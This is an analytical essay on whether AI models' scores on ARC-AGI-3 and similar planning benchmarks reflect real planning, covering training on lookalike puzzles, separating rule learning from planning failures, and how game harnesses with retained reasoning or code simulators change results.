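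A developer can ask a model to write new puzzles in the style of the public ones and solve them. A program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, then repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, the training data would cover the possible puzzles so densely that any hidden puzzle would closely resemble some the model had trained on. The model would then have little or no need to adapt during the test, even though the hidden puzzles had never leaked.

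The argument depends on the hidden puzzles resembling the public ones, since otherwise the developer would be training the model on the wrong kind of puzzle. Something very similar happened in Procgen. The important difference is that the researchers there counted the training levels, whereas the foundation has to guess what a company's model trained on.

Its main evidence comes from testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation gave the model puzzles as grids of digits, in a prompt that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours. In its reasoning, the model nevertheless wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)", the colours ARC uses for those digits.

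The model almost certainly associated the format with ARC. If it had assigned ten colours to the ten digits at random, it would have got both of these right once in 90 attempts. It was not using the most common numbering of colours in computer terminals either, because there 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan.

That association is very little evidence that the model had trained on millions of similar puzzles. The colour code is public, along with hundreds of example puzzles and a great deal of software and discussion, so a model would probably have learned it with or without such training.

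The colour code doesn't reveal any answers either. Knowing that 3 means green doesn't help a model work out that a shape should be reflected. Gemini 3.1 Pro also recognised Sokoban behind random strings, and it was again unclear whether this improved its score.

The foundation accepts some of these limits. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say they cannot determine whether the exposure was accidental or intentional. They believe it helps models solve the puzzles but can't say by how much.

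A developer could find out whether training on generated puzzles undermines the test by training two otherwise identical copies of a model, only one of them on such puzzles, and comparing their scores on the hidden puzzles. Outsiders could at least check whether a model scores lower on hidden puzzles that are less like the public ones. Either experiment would be more informative than the colour code.

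This is why the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the public ones and outnumber them by more than four to one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for every private one. But all the games come from one studio, and the technical report explains its design rules in detail, so a developer could follow them to generate similar games.

### Ten familiar domains and two new ones

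*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (January 2026) compared a model's performance on new problems with its performance in new domains. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), on problems from ten competition domains. They generated 4,000 problems with solutions for each domain and set aside a fifth for validation.

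The model solved 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from the same ten domains. Its success rate ranged from 100% in Spanner and Floor-tile to 16% in Satellite. It solved none of the 500 problems from Rover and Briefcase, two domains not used in the fine-tuning.

The researchers also tried three other ways of training the model:

| Training | New problems in the ten domains | Problems in two new domains |
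|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.9% | 0% |
| Arbitrary names, different in every problem | 71.4% | 0% |
| Plans in a more compact format | 72.2% | 0% |
| Compact format, plus rewards for valid plans | 78.1% | 0% |

The number of training problems can be misleading. The model trained on 32,000 problems that used only ten sets of rules, but they looked like separate worlds because the arbitrary names changed from one problem to the next. Practice on these ten sets didn't prepare the model for an eleventh.

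The compact format only removed things like brackets and step numbers, yet the success rate in Blocksworld fell from 90% to 4%. Rewarding the model for valid plans brought the rate back up to 92%. The model's skill evidently depended on formatting details that have nothing to do with planning, and rewards could restore its performance in a familiar domain without helping in a new one.

The model's failed plans in the new domains usually had the right syntax and seldom broke a precondition, but they went round in loops or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model had learned something general about which actions are possible, but it lacked a way to choose the actions that would bring about an unfamiliar goal, which is the essence of means-end inference.

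The researchers warn against generalizing from one small model and two new domains. They also suggest that ten training domains may be too few, and that models might learn to plan in new domains only after much more varied training.

Their caution is justified because a model tends to succeed or fail on problems from the same domain together, which makes the 500 failures closer to two observations than to 500. A model that could handle half of all new domains would still fail in both domains a quarter of the time if the two were chosen at random.

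Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, found a similar pattern in a simpler task. They trained a small network to predict the result of a single action from a large language model's internal representation of the text. For each action, the network ranked 128 possible next states. The table shows how often the correct state was among its top five.

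| Source of the test question | Correct state in the top five |
|---|---|
| Problem seen in training | 99.7% |
| New problem in a familiar domain | 54.6% |
| New domain | 6.6% |
| Random guessing | 3.9% |

The first drop is partly due to harder questions. For problems seen in training, the wrong answers came from anywhere in the domain, so many were easy to rule out. In three of the domains, predicting that nothing would change put the right state in the top five 74% of the time. For new problems, the wrong answers came from the same problem and were much more alike.

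The network also had little to train on, since the nine domains had only 67 problems in total. More problems would probably raise the middle figure, just as more levels helped in Procgen, but they wouldn't expose the network to new rules. Shlomi and colleagues attribute the failure in new domains to the language model's representation of the states, which they didn't train, so a better representation might transfer further.

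### Training that did carry over

Other experiments show that practice on generated worlds can improve results on other tests. NVARC, the team that won the foundation's 2025 competition, relied heavily on generated puzzles to train a 4-billion-parameter model. Chollet and colleagues report that the model solved 24% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 16.5% for the runner-up. People made the hidden puzzles by hand, so practice on program-generated puzzles seems to have carried over to human-made ones.

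It is hard to say how much training on generated puzzles contributed to NVARC's score. The system also trained briefly on the examples in each test puzzle before answering it, and the competition report gives no score for a version trained without the generated puzzles.

It is also not obvious that this improvement should count as transfer, because the generated and hidden puzzles had the same format and drew on the same basic ideas about shapes and colours. The foundation's policy for ARC-AGI-3 treats training on lookalike tasks as "domain-specific overfitting", so the same improvement could count as successful transfer in one study and as overfitting in another.

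CompressARC, which won a prize for its paper in the same competition, took the opposite approach. It starts from a random network with just 76,000 parameters and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve, for about 20 minutes. It solved at least 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 4% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It had no practice on other puzzles that could explain these scores, although its designers did build some assumptions about grids into the network.

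In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), DeepMind researchers tried to train general players by generating a huge variety of games in a simulated 3D world called XLand. Each agent in the final generation trained on 3.4 million tasks. The agents could then make progress in hand-designed games they had not trained on, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. When they had no ready solution, they often moved objects around until something worked. This is useful, but it is closer to trial and error than to planning.

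A follow-up, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), trained an agent to improve over several attempts at the same task. The agent adapted to new hand-designed tasks about as quickly as people, using its memory of earlier attempts and no further training. Practice on generated tasks produced this ability, which is evidence against the idea that dense sampling always replaces adaptation. However, the new tasks took place in the same simulated world as the training tasks, with the same kinds of objects and goals.

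There is also some evidence of transfer between very different tasks. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 generated puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. The model improved on competition mathematics, which was not part of this training.

Such gains don't always come from what the training problems teach. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained a related model on mathematics problems but rewarded it at random, and its score on a mathematics test still rose by about 21 percentage points. They explain that training can bring out habits the model already had. To show that generated puzzles teach something new, an experiment needs to compare training on them with training that uses uninformative rewards like these.

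None of these results directly contradicts the failure of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. XLand's agents had trained on hundreds of thousands of games, while that model had trained on ten domains. The variety of the rules probably matters more than the number of problems, but an experiment that varied the number of domains while keeping the number of problems fixed would test this much better.

### The experience that people bring

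If practice makes a model's success count for less, the same might be true of people. The players who set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 had never seen its games, but they had spent their whole lives handling objects, and many had presumably played video games. They knew that pressing a key usually moves something and that the first level is usually the easiest.

People rely heavily on past experience when they play a new game. When Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game, people took about ten times as long to finish it. One could therefore argue that it is unfair to expect a model to succeed without preparation when people don't. Training a model on many different games may only give it what people get from childhood.

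The reply is that people's experience matches the test less closely. The foundation compares an official test of a model to a person walking into its testing centre for the first time. That person may have played hundreds of games, but nobody designed them to resemble ARC-AGI-3. A model trained on lookalikes has practised specifically for the test.

People also get far less practice than systems trained on generated worlds. At ten minutes a game, a person would need 19 years without sleep to play a million games. People therefore can't prepare by playing so many games that any new one resembles one they know. When they succeed in an unfamiliar game, they must have learned much more from each game they played than the systems do. Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, so for him this difference is decisive.

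Training on generated worlds matters less for deciding whether a system can plan, because searching for a route to the goal counts as planning however much practice the system needed to learn it. But a model that has learned to search and one that has learned 1,000 separate recipes can get the same score on worlds from the training generator. Their scores differ on worlds from a different generator, so success there is much better evidence of planning. A model that succeeds only on familiar kinds of worlds may still be planning with the help of that familiarity, but the test can't show that it is.

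The foundation could also measure how much preparation helps people by letting some newcomers play all 25 public games before trying the hidden ones, and comparing them with people who went straight to the hidden games. If the first group did much better, the baseline would depend heavily on practice, and it would be misleading to compare unprepared people with a model that may have been prepared.

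### What the laboratories have disclosed

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% in March 2026 to nearly 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. It is not publicly clear whether training on similar games contributed. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra describes how it played but not what it trained on. In its July post about GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI discusses the software settings used in the test but doesn't mention training on similar games.

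The foundation had expected companies to target the benchmark. In a Hacker News thread started by intenex, another commenter quotes Chollet as writing in February that if the big laboratories targeted it "like they did for ARC-2, numbers will go up fast". Scores did rise fast, but we would also expect that if the models had simply become much better at unfamiliar games, so the rise alone can't show which explanation is right.

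GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI changed how the surrounding software handled the model's memory. The model stayed the same, so additional training can't explain that increase. Training could still have contributed to the model's underlying ability, or to Astra's much higher score.

Astra's notes are some evidence that it planned. It wrote down the rules of each game in a compact code and listed the steps it intended to take, with the positions of objects in that level. It could not have memorised those details for a hidden level. But training on similar games might have taught it to take such notes and to expect certain kinds of rules, so the notes are stronger evidence that it planned than that its training had not prepared it for the games.

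Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive and sees it as support for the kind of explicit world models he has long advocated. But he thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and complains that little is known about how the system works. Without knowing what it trained on, outsiders can't tell how far its success extends beyond games of this type.

If researchers write a new generator after a company has fixed a model's weights, rather than before as is usual, the model can't have trained on that generator's worlds. It could still have trained on similar worlds by chance, so several independent teams should write generators without knowing each other's designs. If the model did well on worlds from all of them, its success would be hard to explain by training on many worlds like those from any one generator.

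The first official ARC-AGI-3 scores came fairly close to this ideal because companies had released the tested models before the full set of games came out, although the foundation had previewed the format in 2025. Later models could have trained on the public games and imitations of them, so only a new set of games could provide the same assurance for those models.

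## Whether failures come from planning or from learning the rules

A model that loses a game that comes without instructions may be bad at planning, or it may not have learned the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, work out the rules, identify the goal and find a way to reach it, and a mistake in any of these can lose the game. *ARC-AGI-3* gives one score for all four. Ying and colleagues argue that most tests of adaptation have a similar fault, because they measure how well a system performs rather than how it came to understand its surroundings.

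A player that gets each of the four parts right 80% of the time, independently of the others, will win about 41% of its games. A player that plans perfectly but works out the rules in only 41% of games will have the same score, as will one that always learns the rules but plans correctly only 41% of the time.

### Four ways to lose the three-action world

In the three-action world, the plan has to be b, a, c, because b needs P to supply R, and a uses up P when it supplies Q. The table shows four players who fail when they can see which facts hold but have to discover the rules and the goal.

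| Problem | What the player believes | What the player does | Wins if told the rules and goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor exploration | b is not worth trying | starts with a on every attempt | yes |
| Wrong rule | b uses up P, and a does not | starts with a, then tries b | yes |
| Wrong goal | the aim is to get R | does b and stops | yes |
| Bad planning | all the rules and the goal, correctly | starts with a because it supplies Q | no |

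Three of the four start with a and get stuck, so it would be hard to tell them apart from a record of their moves. The player with the wrong rule planned well from false information, because a, b, c would be the right order if b, rather than a, used up P.

*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) describes failures of both kinds by one model, Anthropic's Opus 5. In a game about fusing gems, the model stopped exploring too early. After one fusion failed, it concluded that it should "never combine tier-3 gems", treated its list of recipes as complete, and kept repeating the same plan. In a game about placing guests in rooms, it planned badly with rules it already knew. It had correctly noted which guests could not be neighbours, but it filled the rooms one at a time without looking ahead, and no safe room remained for the last actor among the guests. The researchers offer these cases as illustrations and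 don't say how common each kind is.

### Supplying the rules or asking about them

The simplest way to separate failures of learning from failures of planning is to tell some players the rules. For each game, *Witness* (2026), a set of interactive puzzles, added a card to the model's instructions explaining how to win and how everything worked. The control was a text of the same length that gave general guidance but revealed no rules.

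With the card, Opus played most of the games much more efficiently, and its uncapped action-efficiency scores went far above 100%. The human baseline includes the moves people used to discover the rules, so these scores don't show that Opus plans better than people. But Opus could evidently turn rules into a short series of moves, so in those games its main difficulty without the card was learning the rules.

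Models with extra reinforcement learning tended to use so many tokens reasoning about the card that they ran out before writing a plan. This would look like bad planning in the scores, though a higher token limit might have fixed it.

*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) removes only the need to explore. In its text games, the player receives fixed demonstrations with enough evidence to determine the rule, then has to apply it over several dependent steps. Failure can't come from poor exploration, but the player may still have inferred the wrong rule or used the right one badly.

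A third method is to ask about the rule before the agent acts. In *ICLWorld* (2026), which covers tasks on computers and with robots, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 97.3% of the multiple-choice questions about the rules of computer tasks and 98.0% of those about robot tasks. Yet agents identified the rule and then failed to carry it out in 53–69% of cases. After a wrong answer, they succeeded at most 6% of the time.

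Agents therefore needed to know the rule, but knowing it was far from enough. The remaining obstacle may not be poor planning, since an agent that knows exactly what to do can still click in the wrong place or drop an object. Such errors are a bigger problem for robots than in games played with five keys.

Players also have to keep track of what their moves have done, even when they're given the rules. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that this is the main bottleneck in long games. In its tests, players based on a simulator built from a game's written rules won about 79% of games against leading language models. But a simulator also lets a player practise and look many moves ahead, so the result doesn't show how much of the advantage came from keeping track of the game.

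Models can also write the rules they have inferred as a program, as a coding agent does in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026). The agent checks its program against everything it has seen in the game, then tests plans in it before making a move. If the agent loses, a researcher can run the program to find out whether the rules were wrong or the plan was bad.

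### WorldTest and AutumnBench

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes WorldTest, a general procedure for separating what a player has learned from how it uses that knowledge. The player first explores a world without any goal or reward. It can restart the world at any time and decides when to move on to the test. It knows what kind of task is coming but not the details.

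Their benchmark, AutumnBench, applies this procedure to 43 small grid worlds, including the game Nim and simulations of growing plants and sandcastles. Chance affects what happens in 17 of them. Each world has three tasks:

- **Prediction:** the player watches a recording in which part of the grid eventually disappears from view, then chooses which of six pictures shows the missing part at the end.
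- **Change detection:** one rule changes while the player is acting, and the player has to say when the effect first appeared. A late answer earns partial credit, and one that is too early earns nothing.
- **Planning:** the player has to make part of the grid match a target pattern, without restarting.

The planning task tells players the goal, so they can't fail it merely because they didn't work out what the goal was. Failures on the prediction task come from something other than planning, because players don't have to choose any actions.

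The first version tested five models. The researchers later added Claude Opus 4.6, a model from 2026, to find out whether the benchmark had become too easy. Each model had one attempt per task:

| Player | Prediction | Change detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% |
| o3 | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% |
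| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% |
| Random choices | 16.7% | not comparable | 39.9% |

Across all three tasks, Opus 4.6 averaged 39.9% and people averaged 90.2%. The human figure is generous because the score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 people's attempts, drawn from a pool of 517 recruits. If only five of the 20 people solved a planning problem, the human score for that problem was still 100%.

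Opus 4.6 did better at planning than at prediction, but only by five problems out of 43, which could be due to chance. The difference is therefore weak evidence that it plans well and learns rules badly. The planning tasks also vary greatly in difficulty. Pressing keys at random for up to 1,000 steps reached the target about 40% of the time on average, and always did so in nine of the worlds, so the planning score includes some goals that a player could reach by persistence alone.

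Warrier and colleagues also tested a program that had each world's exact rules. It scored well below people on all three tasks. On planning tasks it searched no more than ten steps ahead, so it could miss longer plans even though it knew every rule.

### What models saw while exploring

The rules of each AutumnBench world form a short program, so the researchers could check which rules had taken effect at least once while a player explored. People triggered 92.5% of the rules on average, Claude 4 Sonnet 82.5%, and the other four original models between 69% and 78%.

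The models had therefore seen most of the rules in action, yet none of the five averaged more than 28% on the tests. Models tended to score higher in worlds where they had triggered more rules, but the correlations were only 0.29 to 0.40. Differences in how many rules a model had triggered accounted for at most 16% of the variation in its scores, so most of the failures must have had another cause.

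One likely cause is that the models didn't experiment in a way that showed which action produced which effect. People often restarted a world and repeated much of what they had just done, perhaps changing one thing. The sequences of actions before and after a restart overlapped by 64% for people and by 19–36% for the models. Claude 4 Sonnet didn't restart at all in 31 of the 43 worlds.

In one world, a blue cell moved whenever the model pressed a key. The model concluded in its notes that the left arrow moved the cell right and the other three arrows moved it left. In the recording used for the test, the cell moved even when nobody pressed anything. The notes don't mention waiting a turn, which could have exposed the mistake during exploration. This failure belongs under both exploration and rule learning, because the model inferred a false rule from a badly chosen set of experiments.

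Warrier and colleagues also found that models often kept using the rules they had inferred, even after noticing evidence against those rules. The researchers haven't tested whether making models restart or wait more often would improve their scores.

### The reading of 160 replays

In May 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, tried to find where models went wrong by reading what they wrote as they played. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays from the public games. On the hidden games, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding tools compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

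The most common problem was that a model identified what an action did but never inferred a general rule from it. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By its fourth step, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had observed another key apply the paint. It never inferred that it should turn the container first to control where the paint went, and it scored zero.

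ARC Prize attributes this failure to a false model of the world, but bad planning could have produced the same replay. If Opus hadn't learned that the container's position decided where the paint went, it was missing a rule. If it had learned this and had identified which pattern to copy, it failed to combine two known actions. Asking it to predict the result of turning and then dipping would have helped to show which explanation was right.

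Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 took ls20, in which the player changes a symbol to match an object, for Breakout, an arcade game about knocking out bricks with a ball. It then spent its moves testing a theory that didn't apply. Recalling a familiar game interfered with learning the rules of the new one, and the model might have planned well if it had been playing Breakout.

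A model can win a level without understanding the rules. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept acting on a version of its old theory and never recovered. Its persistence on the second level is better evidence of means-end inference than its win on the first, because it was choosing actions that would have worked if its theory had been true.

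GPT-5.5 had a different weakness. In the same game, it correctly identified the two targets and the second character but never committed to a plan based on them. GPT-5.5 hadn't returned its reasoning in the standard test, so the staff used a separate mode that asked it to describe its thinking, and it may have played differently in that mode. The analysis also doesn't count how often each problem occurred.

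In September, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra, with software that preserved its reasoning between moves, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This fits ARC Prize's observation that leading models play efficiently once they understand a game, and suggests that learning the rules had been the main obstacle. But if finishing a level is the main evidence that a model understood it, a model that understood the rules but planned too badly to finish would be recorded as not having understood them.

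### Two abilities within planning

Planning may involve more than one ability, even when a model has all the rules. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) studied this with 1,040 questions about formal planning domains. Sukai Huang also led the earlier study of the small model that answered disguised Blocksworld problems with ordinary moves.

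Some of the questions are about single steps, such as which actions are possible now and what an action would change. Others are about everything that could happen later, including which facts or actions are reachable (can become true or possible at some point) and which facts are landmarks (every successful plan has to make them true).

The three-action world shows the difference. The table of rules shows that a and b are both possible at the start, and that a would replace P with Q. Seeing that a makes G unreachable requires looking further ahead. Q and R are landmarks, because no plan can reach G without both. A solver that can only work out which actions are possible and what they change will rate a and b as equally good.

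To find out whether one ability could explain the results, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates how able each test-taker is and how difficult each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the version that fitted best after a penalty for complexity, the probability of a correct answer is

σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty for each, and σ converts the difference between each ability and its difficulty into a probability. Because the probabilities multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If a model has a 90% chance on the first part and a 10% chance on the second, it answers correctly 9% of the time, and perfecting the first would raise this only to 10%.

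The first ability mostly concerns single actions and their results, and the second mostly concerns reachability and landmarks. Larger models were much better at the first. In the analysis, each unit increase in the logarithm of model size was associated with an increase of 4.34 in the first ability and 0.07 in the second. Writing out step-by-step reasoning was associated with an increase of 1.81 in the first and a slight decrease in the second.

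Questions about which actions could ever become possible were the hardest. Models got 2.9% right when they had to write the answer themselves, but about 66% when they chose from four options. High scores on multiple-choice questions, such as those in ICLWorld, may therefore overstate what a model could work out unaided.

Huang and colleagues then gave a 27-billion-parameter model a complete list of what was reachable. Its score on questions about reachable facts rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When it had to write its own program to produce the list, its score fell to 35.4%, mostly because it translated the problem wrongly or its program searched incorrectly. The researchers conclude that the model can use such a list but can't reliably make one.

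The evidence for a separate second ability is mixed. The complete list raised the score on reachable actions by only three points and slightly lowered the score on landmarks. Letting the model learn from notes on its earlier attempts raised the landmark score by about 12 points, more than it raised any of the three single-step scores reported with it. So general help can improve performance on landmark questions, at least for this model.

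All the models were also small, with no more than 27 billion parameters, and larger ones may well have the second ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more than half of the Floortile problems in Corrêa and colleagues' experiment, even though a bad move in Floortile can make the goal unreachable. GPT-5 did much worse on those problems, which fits the two-ability account better.

### What each pattern shows about means-end inference

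Means-end inference needs both abilities, because a solver has to know what each action does and which actions still leave a way to the goal. It doesn't require the solver to have discovered the rules. This makes some failures strong evidence against it and others almost irrelevant:

| Pattern | What it suggests about means-end inference |
|---|---|
| Fails alone but wins when told the rules and goal | It works, and the problem was learning about the world |
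| Acts consistently on a false rule and fails | It may work well, but from false information |
| Wins while believing a false rule | The win is little evidence either way |
| Knows the rules and goal, and predicts single actions correctly, but chooses moves that lead to dead ends | It is weak, unless a tight limit on thinking or memory is to blame |
| Cannot predict single actions even with the rules stated | It lacks the information it needs to begin |

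The best evidence against means-end inference therefore comes from worlds with stated rules. Opus 5's trouble with the guests' rooms is a small example. The poor answers about reachability are a larger one, but only for small models. The very low ARC-AGI-3 scores from early 2026 are much weaker evidence, especially for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which planned well when given the rules and goals.

The comparison is only suggestive, however, because formal planning problems and video games are very different tasks. A much better test would be to run the early 2026 models on the same ARC-AGI-3 games with and without rule cards. If the cards raised their scores from under 1% to near the human level, the original failures would be almost no evidence of poor planning. If the scores barely changed, and the models could still predict what each action would do, the failures would be strong evidence of poor planning.

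## Whether the model or the software around it does the planning

A language model needs another program, called a harness, to play a video game. The harness sends the model each screen, carries out the action it picks, and controls how much of the earlier play it sees on the next turn. In early 2026, models scored near zero on ARC-AGI-3 with a very plain harness. By December, models had scored up to 100%, but the highest scores came with a different harness. Some of the improvement may therefore come from software that stores information, runs simulations or searches on the model's behalf.

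### Scores on the hidden games

ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 hidden games. The best score in March was 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and fifteen days later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter.

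ARC Prize's *Results*, which covers scores up to November 20, lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, without naming the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports much lower Standard scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. Faisal's adapter scores for the OpenAI and Google models match those in *Results*, so Fable 5.2's 97.7% almost certainly comes from the adapter too.

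| Model | Month of 2026 | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness changes which model comes first. GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 by about two points in the adapter but loses to it by about eleven in the Standard harness. Perhaps Fable 5.2 writes better notes.

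The rise in the Standard column is the best evidence that the models themselves improved. Under the launch prompt given in *ARC-AGI-3*, a model's whole reply carried over to the next turn, and the Standard harness still allows essentially the same thing. Weaker models also continued to do badly. On the results page, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% in October and Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%.

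Astra's Standard score of 62.7% is what a model would get if it finished every level but used 26% more actions than the human baseline, because the formula squares the ratio of actions. The score therefore doesn't mean that Astra lost more than a third of its games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, so Astra probably outplayed the average person even in the Standard harness.

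ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This almost certainly refers to the adapter runs, because a player that efficient could hardly score only 62.7%. The median includes the moves people spent exploring, so Astra must have learned the rules quickly and carried out its plans efficiently.

### The working that disappeared between moves

OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. On the next turn, the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the theories and plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again.

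The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold about 42 screens, and an action that sets off an animation can use up several. A player on a later level might no longer see the tutorial where it learned the controls.

OpenAI switched on two settings. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, and compaction summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

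OpenAI has an interest in this result, since its post ends by recommending its newer interface to customers. The post also reports only the combined effect of the two settings, on public games. Astra's 37-point gap on the hidden games, which ARC Prize measured itself, is better evidence that memory matters.

ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The table gives the scores and the approximate cost of each run:

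| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Extra effort raised the score by 24 points in the Standard harness but made no difference in the adapter. This is probably because a model without its earlier working has to rebuild its understanding on every turn, and more thinking helps it do this. When it can keep its understanding, a moderate amount of thinking is enough. More effort also made the runs cheaper, because Astra needed fewer actions.

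Forgetting does much more harm when a player has to discover the rules. Suppose a player in the three-action world forgets everything after each move but has the rules on a card. After action b, P and R hold, and the player can work out from the card that a and then c will reach the goal. Without the card, the player has to remember that a once used up P. If it forgets, it may start every attempt with a and get stuck in the same place. This would look like bad planning, although each choice was reasonable given what the player still knew.

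Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allowing general settings that every customer can use. Different companies would then play under different conditions, which he considers acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. (The claim in the article's title compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the harder hidden ones, so it doesn't show that Sol was better.)

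### Games rewritten as programs

Some harnesses go beyond memory and have the model write the rules of a game as a program. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes one called Schema, which divides the work into two problems. The first, state grounding, is to turn the coloured grid into objects, variables and relations that a program can track. The second, mechanism discovery, is to work out how these change with each action and write the rule as code.

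Schema then tests the code against the history of the game so far. If the code predicts that a key moves a block left and the recording shows it moving right, the model has to revise the code. The system plans inside the resulting simulator, where mistakes use up no actions in the real game, and revises both the code and the plan when the real game turns out differently.

In the three-action world, a player with such a program could try all six orders of the actions in the simulator and find b, a, c without making a move. But it could do this only after seeing what each action does. The player might have to lose once by starting with a, and the program would then preserve what the player learned.

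Schema's scores on the public games are very high. GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same weights each time, scored 13.3% in ARC Prize's harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's settings and 95.4% in Schema. A combination of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored 99.0% in Schema.

These results are somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or a higher reasoning effort, and kept the higher score. But luck alone can't explain the result. Playing every game twice and keeping the better score would raise a system's average from 38.3% to at most about 62%.

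Google DeepMind had applied the same idea to board and card games in 2025, under the name "code world models". A language model received the rules in English and some records of play, then wrote a Python program that listed the legal moves, computed the next position and detected the end of the game. A standard search method used the program to play out many possible continuations, spending more time on the promising ones. The researchers invented four of the ten test games so that they could not have appeared in any model's training data. In nine of the ten games, the system did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly.

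A high score from a system with many parts doesn't show which part was responsible. Rodionov's earlier coding agent wrote a simulator, simplified it on a schedule and checked it by replaying everything that had happened. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) examines which of these accounted for that agent's score, using four nested versions of an agent, the first of which works only in text.

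A simulator may not be necessary. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, keeps a game's history in a log outside the conversation, so the model can retrieve only the parts it needs. Its developers cite research in which Schema and another specialised harness used 4.2–5.8 times as many tokens as this method for similar scores. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won ARC Prize's 2026 paper award for a related approach, in which the model uses code to search a complete record of its play. If a good record is enough, much of Schema's benefit may come from better memory, with the simulator as one way of organising it.

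### Knowledge that comes with the software

A harness can also contain the answers. The ARC Prize Foundation released one that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people made. Like Block's lookup table, it needs no understanding of the games, and it would fail on hidden ones.

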